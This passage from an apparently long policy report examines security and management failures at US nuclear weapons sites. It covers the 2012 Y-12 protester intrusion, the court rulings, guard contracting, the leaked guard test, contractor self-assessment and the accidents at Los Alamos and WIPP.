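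Walls only delay intruders until guards respond, and the guards at Y-12 did not realise that anyone was attacking. Armed intruders would have faced the same broken camera and inattentive officers, and could have used the time to start breaking through the wall. The intrusion does not show that they could have entered the building and escaped with uranium. Outsiders cannot tell how far they would have got, because how long the wall would delay them is secret.

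Brigadier General Sandra Finan, who reviewed NNSA's security organisation after the intrusion, thought managers had prepared for a terrorist assault and assumed this would also equip them for anything smaller. As a result, she told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, they ignored lesser threats such as protests. A protest also tests guards differently, because they have to stop unarmed people without killing them. The three intruders had walked through several zones where guards were allowed to use lethal force, and Sanchez was relieved that nobody had shot an elderly nun.

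### The protesters in court

Prosecutors first charged the three with trespassing, a minor offence, and damaging government property. When the defendants refused to plead guilty, prosecutors replaced the trespassing charge with sabotage, under a law from the Second World War that allows up to 20 years in prison. A jury convicted them on both counts. The judge sentenced Walli and Boertje-Obed to 62 months and Rice to 35.

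A federal appeals court reversed the protesters' sabotage convictions by two votes to one in May 2015. Sabotage requires an intent to injure, interfere with or obstruct the national defence. In *USA v. Megan Rice* (2015), the Sixth Circuit majority took national defence to mean the country's capacity to wage war and defend itself against attack. The government therefore had to prove that the protesters consciously wanted to impair that capacity, or knew that their actions were practically certain to do so.

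The intrusion had delayed a shipment and led the government to close Y-12 for 15 days, but the majority found that it had "zero effect" on the nation's ability to fight. Y-12 makes parts for nuclear weapons but does not store the weapons themselves, and the government did not claim that the closure had weakened the arsenal. The judges contrasted the case with an earlier one in which protesters had used a jackhammer on the lid of a missile silo, hoping to disable the missile.

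Prosecutors also noted that the three had said they wanted nuclear disarmament. The majority replied that disarmament was the three's motive, but that their immediate intent in painting slogans and hanging banners was to protest.

Judge Danny Boggs disagreed. He thought a reasonable jury could conclude that the protesters intended to obstruct weapons production, since Walli had testified that he wanted "all the criminal activities to stop". He argued that the law did not require any particular amount of interference, and that destroying a load of artillery shells would be sabotage however many other shells the army had.

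The convictions for damaging property stood, but the court also threw out those sentences because the trial judge had calculated the sentences for both crimes together. It expected the recommended range for the new sentences to be substantially below the time the three had already served. The ABA Journal reported that they could soon be free.

At their trial, the protesters argued that they had helped Y-12 by exposing its weaknesses. The prosecutor answered that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a tragedy even though they led to better airline security. At a congressional hearing in September 2012, Joe Barton, a Texas Republican, had asked Rice to stand and thanked her for revealing the site's problems.

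### The guards and their managers

The guard company dismissed Kirk Garland, the first officer to reach the protesters, on 10 August 2012. He had worked at nuclear weapons sites for 30 years. According to POGO, the company accused him of turning his back on the intruders. Garland did not remember doing so, and Rice told POGO that Garland had never taken his eyes off them. POGO called him a scapegoat and wanted the company to reinstate him. Turner said in September that Garland might get his job back because of a protest by his union.

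The Inspector General's account supports some of the criticism of Garland, who could have lost control of his weapon if the intruders had been violent. But they had cut every fence and reached the wall before he arrived, so his mistakes did not let them in. The officers who missed them on camera and silenced the alarm had more opportunity to stop them.

Garland was not the only guard punished. Daniel Poneman, the Deputy Secretary of Energy, testified in September 2012 that five members of the guard force had been fired, demoted or suspended without pay. Three senior managers at the guard company and three at B&W Y-12 retired or lost their posts. NNSA had hired the two companies separately, but after the intrusion it put the guards under the operator's control. The guard company later lost its contract.

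DOE also removed its top three nuclear security officials at headquarters from their security duties and reassigned or removed three federal officials at Y-12. Turner did not regard reassignment and retirement as real accountability. In March 2013, Poneman told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that some disciplinary proceedings were still under way.

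## Guard contracts and the merger of Y-12 with Pantex

When the protesters broke into Y-12, the operator, B&W Y-12, looked after the cameras and sensors, but the guards worked for another company, WSI-Oak Ridge, under a separate federal contract. NNSA put the guards under the operator about a month later. NNSA took almost two years to replace the operator, through a competition it had planned before the break-in.

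### One company's cameras and another's guards

B&W Y-12's contract covered security at the plant as a whole, including the sensors and tests of their performance, but expressly excluded the guards. NNSA hired WSI directly to staff and train the guard force. If the guards disliked a piece of equipment, WSI had to persuade B&W Y-12 to change it or ask NNSA to step in.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General thought this arrangement had led to conflicting priorities over a new alarm system. NNSA had chosen the system, Argus, from Livermore, in 2004 to combine alarms and entry control at all its sites. B&W Y-12 installed it, and WSI's guards had to rely on it. WSI raised many concerns and in some cases recommended a delay. A working group from both companies then identified the problems it considered significant for security. B&W Y-12's project manager decided that many of these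 did not affect the protection of nuclear material, relabelled them "enhancements" and left them for another department to handle later. After the intrusion, he could not tell investigators how many of the problems had been fixed.

A later audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), appears to describe the same dispute in more detail. Future users of the system had complained by June 2011, about six months before the plant began switching to it. They had listed almost 150 faults by September and almost 200 by October, of which 36 were critical to how the system worked. The project manager postponed dealing with the faults until after the switch. Security officials were also asked not to raise them at daily project meetings.

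The maps on the alarm screens also slowed people down when an alarm sounded, because they showed car parks and other clutter and used different place names from those the operators knew. The plant had kept its old sensors and wiring to save money, and Argus was more sensitive than the system it replaced, so false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 per cent when it came into use. The guards who disregarded the alarms in July 2012 had probably been dealing with that increase for months.

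A single company might also have put its deadline ahead of its guards' complaints, but its managers would have had to answer for the guards' performance as well as the schedule. B&W Y-12 finished the project on time and could leave WSI to deal with the results.

Poor communication between the operator and the guard contractor had caused trouble before. In 2006 the Inspector General reported that 90 new concrete barriers at Y-12 had gun ports too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. The guard contractor could have sent the operator the right measurements before construction but did not. The same inspection found that the operator had received $525,000 for completing three security upgrades, although two were late.

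### The show-cause letter and the leaked examination

On 10 August 2012, the day WSI dismissed Kirk Garland, an NNSA contracting officer wrote to B&W Y-12, giving it 30 days to show why the government should not move to terminate its contract (Huotari, 2012, *Y-12 cameras weren't working, guards failed to react, federal letter says*). Her complaints included the broken cameras, the guards' failure to react to the alarms, and the time their patrol took to arrive. B&W Y-12 therefore had to answer for guards who worked for another company at the time.

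NNSA did not carry out the threat. By 29 August it had transferred WSI's contract to B&W Y-12, which made WSI a subcontractor, and WSI had cancelled plans to cut 70 guard jobs.

DOE's security inspectors began a full inspection of the plant on 27 August. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August, one of them noticed a test of security knowledge in the patrol vehicle of the WSI supervisor escorting him. A sample of guards was due to take the test the next day.

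The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how the test reached the guards. The inspectors had sent the test, with answers, to B&W Y-12 and NNSA's local office so they could check that the questions suited the site. The recipients were "trusted agents", people who may see a test in advance if they keep it secret. B&W Y-12 forwarded it to a WSI manager who was not a trusted agent, and he sent it to two officers. One of them mentioned the questions at a meeting of guard supervisors the next day, then emailed the questions to the shift captains as a study aid. At least two captains passed them on, and a lieutenant made copies for ordinary guards.

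Everyone involved at WSI denied any intention to cheat. The Inspector General had no direct proof of intent but doubted the denials, because the document was clearly marked as a test and the officer's email to the captains had warned that it would not be a good idea for a guard to have the questions "in hand during an audit". When WSI investigated, the officer handed in a copy of the email without those words. He said he had thought of altering the message, decided against it, and then printed the altered version by mistake. WSI dismissed him for being less than truthful, though the Inspector General could not establish whether he had attempted a cover-up.

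On 31 August B&W Y-12 sent WSI a cure notice, a formal demand to correct its failures, and WSI later lost the contract. But the leak of the test questions had begun with B&W Y-12, whose security official said he had handled test questions the same way at another site. NNSA blamed that official for abusing his position as a trusted agent. The Inspector General thought the deeper problem was that federal security staff knew too little about guarding to check the questions themselves, so the inspectors had to ask the contractor.

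Replacing WSI dealt with the company whose staff had circulated the test, but Oak Ridge had a longer history of staff seeing tests in advance. In 2004 the Inspector General found that two members of the guard force had seen computer simulations of four test scenarios beforehand, and heard reports of similar conduct going back to the mid-1980s. To prevent further leaks, the inspectors in 2012 began using emails that recipients could not forward, and in at least one case they checked the questions with site staff in person.

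### A merger planned before the break-in

In January 2013 NNSA awarded a single contract for Y-12 and Pantex to Consolidated Nuclear Security (CNS), a partnership led by Bechtel. The award came less than six months after the intrusion but was not a response to it. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) dates the competition to fiscal year 2012, which was almost ten months old when the protesters arrived. By August 2012 NNSA had also set up one federal office to oversee both plants.

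*After GAO upholds protests, NNSA to request more info from Y-12, Pantex* (Huotari, 2013) put the contract's value at about $23 billion. Two other teams had bid, one formed by Jacobs and Fluor and the other led by Babcock & Wilcox. Oak Ridge Today noted that Babcock & Wilcox was already the lead company at both plants, under separate contracts.

The same company led the operator at both Y-12 and Pantex, so a difference between companies is a poor explanation for Pantex's quicker camera repairs. The plants had different managers, which may account for some of the gap, but they also had different rules on substitutes for broken equipment.

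Both losing teams protested to GAO, which audits federal agencies and rules on disputes over their contracts. GAO upheld part of their case on 29 April 2013 in *Nuclear Production Partners LLC; Integrated Nuclear Production Solutions LLC*. The successful complaint concerned the savings each bidder had promised from running the plants together, not security. POGO's *DOE Error Causes Contracting Redo* quotes GAO's finding that NNSA had "failed to make meaningful assessments" of those savings.

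NNSA asked the three teams for more information and kept CNS as its choice. The Babcock & Wilcox team protested again, arguing that NNSA had done too little to correct its mistake and challenging almost every part of the evaluation. GAO rejected this protest in late February 2014 (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014, *GAO Dismisses B&W-Led Protest of NNSA Y-12/Pantex Contract*). CNS took over on 1 July 2014.

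B&W Y-12 ran the plant for another 23 months after the intrusion. During that time, the average time to repair a camera at Y-12 fell to 6.5 hours, so the clearest improvement in the record came before the operator changed. The improvement followed a new priority rating, close attention from Congress and a threat to terminate the contract. Any of these could have caused it, as could B&W Y-12's hope of winning the new competition.

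### What the 2015 audit found

The Inspector General began auditing the alarm system in January 2013 and reported in August 2015, about a year after CNS took charge. B&W Y-12 had completed the project in 2013, on schedule and within budget, for a little over $50 million. It had met every formal requirement, but the plant still lacked the single system for alarms and entry control that NNSA had asked for in 2004.

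Argus checked the new federal identity badges at only about 1 per cent of the plant's buildings. Some areas holding nuclear material still relied on a system that Y-12 had built itself and recently upgraded for more than $1 million. That system could not connect to Argus, so alarm operators had to use both systems.

From May 2012 to July 2014, false and nuisance alarms made up more than 35 per cent of the alarms operators handled in an average month. The plant had taken steps to reduce them after the intrusion, and NNSA was replacing the worst sensors, but operators told the auditors that constant interruptions still made them less efficient. Nearly half of the significant faults on the users' list were still unresolved when the auditors reviewed it.

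Consultants whom Y-12 hired in late 2012 for nearly $1.3 million concluded that much of the installation needed redesigning. The plant's review estimated that meeting all its security needs would cost about $300 million. NNSA replied that nobody knew the real cost, and it had no detailed plan or schedule for the work. In the meantime the plant used extra staff to make up for the system's weaknesses. It had also relied on people to cover for faulty equipment before the intrusion, but NNSA said it was now tracking repairs and substitute measures itself.

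The project dated from 2004, although POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* described the system as a result of the break-in. The audit provides little evidence of how well CNS performed, because B&W Y-12 had installed the system and the alarm figures end in CNS's first month. POGO also noted that NNSA had blamed a lack of money but had spent less than 65 per cent of what it set aside. NNSA had made $80 million available, and the Inspector General agreed that poor management was partly to blame.

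### Separating the two plants

The joint contract lasted just over ten years. In November 2021 NNSA awarded its successor, again covering both plants, to Nuclear Production One, a team of Fluor and Amentum. The losing bidders protested the award, alleging a conflict of interest involving a former NNSA employee who had joined one of the team's subcontractors, according to the Exchange Monitor. After a review that lasted through the winter and spring, NNSA cancelled the award and announced a separate competition for each plant. CNS stayed on in the meantime.

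PanTeXas Deterrence won the Pantex contract in June 2024 and took over that November. It could run the plant until 2044 if NNSA exercises every option. Its partners include BWXT, which ran Pantex before CNS, and SOC, which is also a partner in CNS. At Y-12, NNSA has extended CNS's contract to 30 September 2027, more than eight years beyond its original five-year term. That date was unchanged in DOE's list of July 2026.

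NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts* schedules a new award for Y-12 in 2027. The agency now wants to hold one contract competition every other year, because holding several at once makes it hard for bidders to find qualified managers and takes up too much of its officials' time. This schedule limits how readily the agency can use recompetition to punish a security failure, although it says it can change the schedule if an operator performs badly.

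NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) gives a favourable account of recent security at Y-12. In the year to September 2025, CNS cut the Protected Area by about half, which left guards with less ground to cover and should mean fewer sensors to maintain. The project cost more than planned, and NNSA had to drop some of the work. CNS also finished separating the plant's management from that of Pantex a year early.

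DOE's inspectors ran 18 short-notice tests during the year and found no faults. CNS employees acting as trusted agents helped to plan and run the tests, so the results depend on those employees having kept them secret. NNSA also praised CNS's response to "unauthorized entries" to the site, but did not say how many there were or how far anyone got. CNS earned 92 per cent of its overall award fee. The plant's general maintenance backlog grew by about 5 per cent, and NNSA criticised how CNS measured and scheduled repairs, though it did not publish separate figures for security equipment.

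### Who should employ the guards

The government can arrange for guards in four main ways, which differ in who can settle a disagreement between the people watching the screens and the people maintaining the cameras:

| Arrangement | Guards work for | Cameras are the job of | Who can settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate federal contract | A guard company | The operator | NNSA |
| Subcontract | A guard company | The operator | The operator, which pays the guard company |
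| Operator's own force | The operator | The operator | The operator's managers |
| Federal force | The government | The operator | NNSA |

Y-12 provides good evidence against a separate guard contract, at least where NNSA leaves the two companies to settle their differences. The guards knew about faults in the alarm system before it came into use but could not get them fixed. This supports putting the guards under the operator, but there is less evidence that doing so works. Under the subcontract with WSI, the test was leaked within weeks, although those weeks were exceptional. CNS now appears to employ the guards itself, since it prepares the pay comparisons for bargaining with their union. The 2025 tests went well under this arrangement, but by then the plant also had newer equipment and a much smaller area to guard.

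Nobody tried a federal force at Y-12. Its main advantage is that federal guards would not work for a company whose fee depends on their test results. But they would still have their own jobs and reputations to protect, and could be just as tempted to look at the questions beforehand. Unless the government also took over the cameras, guards and equipment would again be under different management, as they were in 2012. NNSA would also need officials who understood guarding. DOE's inspectors said in 2012 that federal staff at many sites did not know enough even to comment on a written test.

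A federal guard force could make standards more uniform. The Inspector General and GAO had both found that DOE's guard forces differed from site to site in management, staffing, training and pay. In November 2011 the Inspector General suggested that merging guard contracts could save money and reduce these differences. But a guard company serving several sites would be separate from the operator at each one, and the intrusion at Y-12 eight months later exposed the weakness of that separation.

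Some failings could occur under any employer. In 2005 the Inspector General found that guards at Oak Ridge spent about 40 per cent less time on combat refresher training than their training plan required. They routinely worked more than 60 hours a week, the limit for safe operations, and signed attendance sheets for training they had not received.

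## Operator self-assessment and federal inspection

In September 2014 NNSA had about 1,600 federal employees, while its operators had more than 34,000 employees at eight sites. A staff of that size can watch only a small part of the work, so NNSA requires each operator to look for its own faults, correct them and share the results through a contractor assurance system. NNSA had reviewed and endorsed Y-12's system about a year before the July 2012 break-in.

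### How a contractor assurance system works

GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2015) describes what NNSA expects of these systems. Suppose that the alarm on a vault door has stopped working. The fault should pass through the system roughly as follows:

1. The operator tests the door during one of its regular self-assessments and finds that no alarm sounds. Experts from outside the site may take part.
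2. Staff enter the fault in a tracking system, rank it by risk and make someone responsible for correcting it.
3. If the fault is serious, they look for the cause. Replacing one switch will not help for long if the whole batch wears out early.
4. Managers follow measurements such as the number of alarms out of service and the average time to repair them, which may reveal a trend that no single fault would.
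5. Senior managers use the results to decide where to spend money, and they pass on the lesson to other parts of the site.
6. NNSA's field office reads the same records and uses them to decide what to inspect and how to rate the operator.

Each operator designs its own system, and NNSA approves a description of it. One site may keep its records in a regularly updated presentation, and another in a live database. The operator of the Kansas City Plant, a factory in Missouri, adapted its parent company's management system.

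Field offices also use transactional oversight, in which federal staff check the operator's work directly. For the vault, someone from the field office would open the door instead of reading the operator's figures on failed alarms. Under NNSA's February 2011 policy, NAP-21, how much federal staff relied on direct checks rather than the operator's own reports depended on the danger of the activity, the reliability of the operator's system and the operator's past performance. They could mostly trust the operator's reports on purchasing or payroll, but were supposed to keep checking high-risk activities such as nuclear safety and security themselves, however good the operator's system became.

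### From a parts factory to the nuclear sites

DOE and NNSA announced in 2002 that they would rely more on operators to monitor themselves. They wanted to hold operators responsible for results and spend less effort checking compliance with each DOE rule. By April 2006 the head of NNSA thought the change was happening too slowly and told the Kansas City Plant, which makes electronic and other non-nuclear parts for weapons, to go further.

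According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2014), the plant had cut its operating requirements from 160 to 71 by 2009. It replaced DOE's quality rules with an international standard that private companies use, and closed its fire department because the city's could do the job. From 2007, a board of federal and contractor staff screened new directives and rejected 235 of the 370, often because they did not apply to a plant without nuclear material. Federal staff had reviewed compliance in every activity, but now concentrated on the riskier ones.

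A consultant hired by the plant's operator credited these changes in a 2008 review with savings of nearly $14 million, so the figure deserves some caution. NNSA and plant officials told GAO that conditions were unusually favourable because the work resembled ordinary manufacturing, it posed little nuclear risk, and the operator belonged to a single company with a reputation for quality. According to GAO, NNSA later concluded that replacing DOE directives with industry standards did not suit nuclear and other high-hazard work.

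The case for change at the nuclear sites rested partly on the cost of security. NNSA's budget for physical security rose from about $360 million in fiscal year 2001 to $728 million in 2008, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014). Much of the new spending followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which DOE demanded larger and better-equipped guard forces. Officials in DOE, NNSA and the Defense Department complained that overly prescriptive rules and excessive oversight were raising costs and making the sites less productive.

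NNSA began reviewing its whole physical security programme in 2009. Its headquarters security office visited the sites and proposed cuts worth up to $53 million, though the sites did not make all of them. Some officials and contractors objected that the proposed cuts included guard posts and patrols they considered critical. In 2010 NNSA replaced DOE's security directives with its own policies, which gave operators more authority to make security decisions and accept risks. DOE and NNSA also carried out fewer security inspections.

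DOE and NNSA had required every operator to have an assurance system since July 2007, and NNSA (2008) had set out how federal staff and operators should use the results. NAP-21 also predicted that NNSA could become smaller as the systems improved. But NNSA issued it without the text of a chapter on how to decide which rules were essential. The chapter's page had only a note that details would follow. Four years later, officials told GAO they had no plans to write the chapter.

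### The unfinished system at Los Alamos

In 2008, before NNSA issued NAP-21, GAO doubted that LANS's new assurance system at Los Alamos would be ready to take over when the 2007 compliance order expired.

LANS could measure whether the laboratory met its deadlines and delivered its products, but not yet the everyday work that led to those results. Laboratory officials considered such measurements essential because they would show a process going wrong before it caused a missed deadline or a security incident. For example, a count of disks that scientists return late is more useful as a warning than a count of missing disks.

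In its own first review of the system, in September 2007, the laboratory found that senior managers used it but that there were gaps across the technical divisions and facilities. The laboratory also questioned whether the measurements meant much. One official said that many managers had taken the training but did not yet see the point of the system.

The laboratory's assessments of its own security were still a problem after LANS replaced the University of California as operator. The field office criticised them in fiscal years 2003, 2005, 2006 and 2007, and DOE's independent inspectors did so in 2008. They said the assessments did not cover enough, left out some of the laboratory's own findings, or did not follow up findings properly. NNSA offered LANS almost $600,000 in fiscal year 2007 to improve the assessments. LANS missed the target, although the field office and the inspectors saw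 progress.

Federal staff were poorly placed to make up for these weaknesses. In October 2007 the field office already had too few security employees to cover most of the laboratory, and their number then fell. NNSA had identified training these employees needed in subjects such as accounting for nuclear material, but had not funded it.

Nearly five years after GAO's report, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contractor Governance* (2013) found that the Los Alamos system was still too immature for NNSA to endorse.

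### Why nobody ordered the repairs at Y-12

B&W Y-12, the operator at Y-12, correctly logged its growing backlog of security repairs, and federal staff could see the list, but nobody made the company carry out the repairs.

Federal officials at the site told the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General that they "could no longer intervene" now that the operator had an assurance system. One official reported being told not to examine how contractors did their work, only whether they accomplished the mission. Officials called this approach "eyes on, hands off".

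The officials had misread NAP-21, which kept high-risk security work under direct federal checks, but their belief had some basis. Neile Miller, NNSA's second most senior official, told the House Committee on Armed Services that the operator controlled repair priorities and substitute measures because of the way the site applied NNSA's own policies. Daniel Poneman, the Deputy Secretary of Energy, said the operator's security authority "appeared to be unconstrained" and blamed NNSA's policies for letting a contractor accept risks on the government's behalf.

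Headquarters did not step in either, because the reports it received were favourable. From at least 2010, the field office's quarterly reports described the guards and physical security systems at Y-12 as performing well. Senior officials later explained that the field office had based these reports on the operator's self-assessments, and NNSA then based its own high ratings on the reports, so both mostly repeated the operator's view that the site was secure.

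Reliance on self-assessment also affected the operator's pay. Loretta Sanchez, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said that B&W Y-12 wrote the first draft of its own annual evaluation, which NNSA officials then reviewed. For fiscal year 2011, the company received an "excellent" rating for security, which contributed to its $51 million fee for running the plant.

Poneman told Congress that the self-assessments focused more on whether procedures were in place than on how well security worked "on the ground". They often missed faults or lacked the analysis to support their conclusions.

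NNSA should have caught these problems through a process called affirmation. Under NAP-21, a team from headquarters and other field offices reviewed each site's assurance system and the federal oversight of it. The team that reviewed Y-12 in 2011 gave the top rating to the field office on every element of its oversight and to the operator, B&W Y-12, on four of the five elements of its system. After the break-in, NNSA decided that these reviews had focused too much on whether a system existed and too little on whether it worked. The 2011 team had recommended that B&W Y-12 make better use of its monitoring to improve operations. The Inspector General thought that applying this advice to the repair backlog might have reduced one of the main causes of the breach.

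DOE's independent inspectors had been more sceptical. Sanchez quoted a *Washington Post* report that they had visited Y-12 two years before the break-in and found inoperable cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards. These were probably not all the same cameras that were broken during the break-in in July 2012, since the important one had been out of service for about six months by then. According to Sanchez, DOE reduced what operators had to do to correct the problems inspectors found in 2011. The inspectors could not order repairs. Poneman defended that limit because he wanted the managers in charge of a site to remain responsible for fixing its problems, and the inspectors could tell him if the managers failed to do so.

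Sandia's self-assessments, like those at Y-12, found too few problems. Managers there carried out 240 assessments of worker safety between 2006 and 2012, and only three found a problem serious enough to require a formal plan to correct it. Outside reviewers found many serious and repeated faults in the same area. The Inspector General thought the managers lacked the training and tools to do better. At the Nevada test site, however, auditors found no material problems with the operator's system.

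### The argument over detailed checking

Before the break-in, many critics thought the government was checking its operators too much. Members of a National Academy of Sciences panel that had reported on the laboratories told the subcommittee that safety and security had improved so much that they no longer needed the same special attention. Laboratory directors complained that regulation and oversight reduced productivity. The House had passed a defence bill that would have limited the Energy Secretary's power to choose how to oversee NNSA's contractors.

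This criticism continued after the Y-12 intrusion. In 2013 the National Research Council and the National Academy of Public Administration argued that excessive oversight and burdensome security rules had harmed the quality of the laboratories' science. A congressional advisory panel led by Norman Augustine and Admiral Richard Mies criticised transactional oversight in 2014, as did a commission on the national laboratories in 2015.

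Some critics argued that heavy oversight could weaken security. Mies's earlier study of NNSA security, in 2005, blamed long-standing problems on unclear accountability and excessive bureaucracy. If several offices check the same vault, each can assume that another will deal with the alarm. Baker and Hamilton had found a similar problem at Los Alamos in 2000. Michael Turner, the subcommittee's chairman, thought something similar had happened at Y-12, where there was "plenty of paperwork" but nobody acted on the problems.

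The reviewers of the intrusion thought NNSA had trusted its operators too much. A task force set up by NNSA's administrator, apparently the one led by Brigadier General Sandra Finan, found that the agency relied "overwhelmingly" on federal staff reviewing the operators' data instead of assessing performance themselves. Poneman told Congress that burdensome rules had not caused the breach. He opposed the House bill, arguing that the government had to maintain strong oversight because it would bear the consequences of a nuclear accident and had promised to indemnify its contractors for billions of dollars.

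GAO had also questioned in April 2012 whether cutting DOE's rules had brought any benefit, because the department had not established that the original rules were burdensome. In 2014, GAO had similar trouble determining whether the security reforms had helped. Officials at several sites believed the reforms had saved money and made work easier, but NNSA had few figures to support this.

Both sides can be partly right, because transactional oversight covers very different activities. Federal officials may approve the wording of an escort procedure or walk along a fence to see whether the cameras work. Approving the wording can take up a scientist's time without making anything safer. Walking the fence would have exposed the broken camera at Y-12, and might have led to a repair if the official had been able to order one. The complaints about the quality of science came mainly from the laboratories,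 so they are a weak reason for checking less at a plant whose main security task is guarding stored uranium.

### What a mock attack can show

After the break-in, the Energy Secretary ordered DOE's independent inspectors to stage mock attacks within 12 months at every site with Category I nuclear material. In these force-on-force tests, a team of mock attackers tries to reach the material while the site's guards try to stop them. The Secretary also wanted the inspectors to test a wider range of threats and give little or no notice.

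A mock attack can expose failures in how the parts of a security system work together, which a review of each part can miss. In May 2012, DOE inspectors tested the alarms at Y-12 and found a high probability of detecting intruders. The alarms did go off when the protesters cut the fences two months later, but the inspectors' test had not covered how the guards would respond.

Suppose that sensors detect 95 of 100 intrusions, guards recognise 60 of those as real, and a patrol arrives in time for 40 of the 60. A test of the alarms alone would score the site at 95 per cent, although the site would stop only 40 per cent of intruders. Guards who checked every alarm properly could raise that figure far more than better sensors could. Managers could not work out whether to improve the sensors, the guards' checks or the patrols by looking at a list of equipment and procedures.

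Performance tests are less reliable when a guard force knows the date, because it can repair equipment, cancel leave and put its best people on duty. Inspectors therefore want the tests to be a surprise. The leaked examination at Y-12 showed how easily a warning can spread.

Mock attacks also reveal little about how well secrets are protected. They would not have caught the Los Alamos worker who printed classified pages and took them home, because she was allowed in the vault. A comparable test would be to ask an employee to carry a dummy document out and see whether an escort or guard noticed.

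### The rules since 2012

In response to the intrusion, DOE took back some of the authority it had delegated. Poneman announced that NNSA would withdraw the security policies it had used in place of DOE's, and that a single set of DOE directives would apply everywhere. NNSA could still add instructions on how to carry them out.

Progress after that was uneven. By 2014 NNSA had started and then dropped a security inspection programme, and had reorganised its headquarters security office twice. Some of its officials described the period as "chaotic" or "dysfunctional". The task force had asked for a clear long-term security plan as a priority, but GAO found that NNSA had made these changes without one. Part of the trouble was that NNSA had no permanent head between January 2013 and April 2014, only three acting ones.

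The assurance systems remained in use. NNSA told the Inspector General in December 2012 that it would overhaul its approach, but NAP-21 was still in force when GAO reported in May 2015. NNSA had stopped the affirmation reviews after the Y-12 break-in and had not replaced them. It began a project to judge whether the systems were effective but never finished it.

Without guidance from headquarters, the seven field offices had developed different ways of deciding how far to trust an operator. Five told GAO that they had complete procedures for judging an operator's system, but some used rating scales and others only a general description. One office let the operator judge its own system. Three of the seven relied significantly on operators' systems to oversee security, even after the security failure at Y-12. GAO did not ask which security tasks this reliance covered, so these offices may still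 have checked the protection of nuclear material directly.

Operators' own reports also continued to influence their pay. When NNSA (2015) rated Consolidated Nuclear Security, the new operator of Y-12 and Pantex, it listed the company's assurance system among its sources, along with reviews by federal offices. Using an operator's information is reasonable if federal staff have tested it, but NNSA had no guidance on how much weight to give it.

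The August 2026 security order again gives operators more freedom, but unlike NNSA's 2010 policies, it lets only federal officials accept security risks. An operator therefore could not decide on its own, as B&W Y-12 did, that patrols were an acceptable long-term substitute for cameras, unless its federally approved security plan allowed it.

This safeguard depends on officials who have the time and knowledge to question a plan, and on inspectors who can test it. Field offices warned NNSA in 2013 that they might not have enough staff with the right skills, and might come to depend on operators' information without being able to judge its quality. NNSA began studying the offices' staffing needs but abandoned the study, and in 2015 it could not tell GAO whether it had enough qualified people.

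## The accidents that cost LANS its contract

In December 2015, NNSA decided not to extend its contract with LANS and to invite rival bids to run the laboratory. LANS had lost its chance of an extension mainly because of safety accidents and weak management, and security failures played a much smaller part. In the worst accident, in 2014, a drum of the laboratory's nuclear waste burst in a federal repository, which closed for about three years.

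### Plutonium rods and a stalled plutonium facility

A nuclear chain reaction can start by accident in plutonium. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, and most of them escape from a small piece of metal without splitting other atoms. If several pieces lie close together, neutrons leaving one can split atoms in the next, and the reaction may sustain itself. The burst of radiation could kill anyone standing nearby, though the plutonium would not explode like a weapon. Nuclear workers call this a criticality accident and prevent it by limiting how much plutonium they put in one place and how close together the pieces are.

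In August 2011, technicians in the laboratory's plutonium facility broke these limits by lining up eight plutonium rods on a table to photograph them. No chain reaction started. In June 2013 the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused work in the facility because of wider weaknesses in criticality safety.

Parts of the facility stayed shut for more than two years, far longer than in the 2004 shutdown. LANS restarted several major operations in the year to September 2015, according to NNSA's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Fiscal Year 2015 Performance Evaluation Report* (2015), but the laboratory still could not support the goals Congress had set for disposing of surplus nuclear material. It also had to renegotiate its deadlines for making, studying and inspecting weapon parts. LANS met all but one of the revised deadlines, and NNSA rated its weapons work "very good". The renegotiation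 probably softened the effect of the pause on LANS's rating.

### The drum that burst underground

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) near Carlsbad, New Mexico, is a repository about 2,150 feet underground for waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. In February 2014 a 55-gallon drum from Los Alamos burst there.

The drum contained nitrate salts, a by-product of recovering plutonium from scrap. Before shipping the salts, workers had to mix in a moisture absorbent. The directions called for inorganic cat litter, which is made of minerals and does not burn. According to Physics Today's *Report faults management at Los Alamos and DOE for nuclear waste accident*, the accident board found that a laboratory manager misread the directions and the workers used a wheat-based litter instead. A mistake in a procedure is especially dangerous because workers who follow the procedure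 will repeat the mistake in every drum they pack. POGO (2014) accused LANS of making unauthorised changes to its waste-handling procedures.

Nitrates supply oxygen to whatever burns with them, so the wheat-based litter could act as a fuel and react with the nitrate salts even with little air in the drum. The reaction gave off heat, which made it go faster, and the pressure eventually forced the lid open. A separate technical team reported in March 2015 that the drum also held a neutralising agent, and called the contents a "potentially reactive" mixture, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mix of cat litter, salts blamed for accident at nuclear waste storage* (2015). The team was sure that a heat-producing reaction had popped the lid, but could not be certain what had set it off.

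The burst drum released plutonium and americium into the repository's air. Tests found low levels of internal contamination in 21 workers and trace amounts of both elements off the site, according to the Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015). Some of the contaminated air had bypassed the filters and escaped through an exhaust duct. The accident board judged that the release above ground was preventable. LANS did not run the repository, so it was not to blame for the ventilation.

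The board also faulted DOE's own overseers at Los Alamos for the drum. ExchangeMonitor reported in 2018 that a subcontractor had done the packing, but LANS was responsible for its subcontractors.

Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz announced that the repository would reopen in 2016, but the reopening was delayed until the following year. While it was closed, Los Alamos had nowhere to send such waste, and several of its own waste facilities were still not operating in 2015. NNSA and LANS agreed in January 2016 to pay $74 million to settle New Mexico's claims over the accident, according to Physics Today's *What went wrong with the Los Alamos contract* (2016). The settlement did not include the cost of cleaning up and reopening the repository, which DOE had to pay.

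### How LANS lost its fee for 2014

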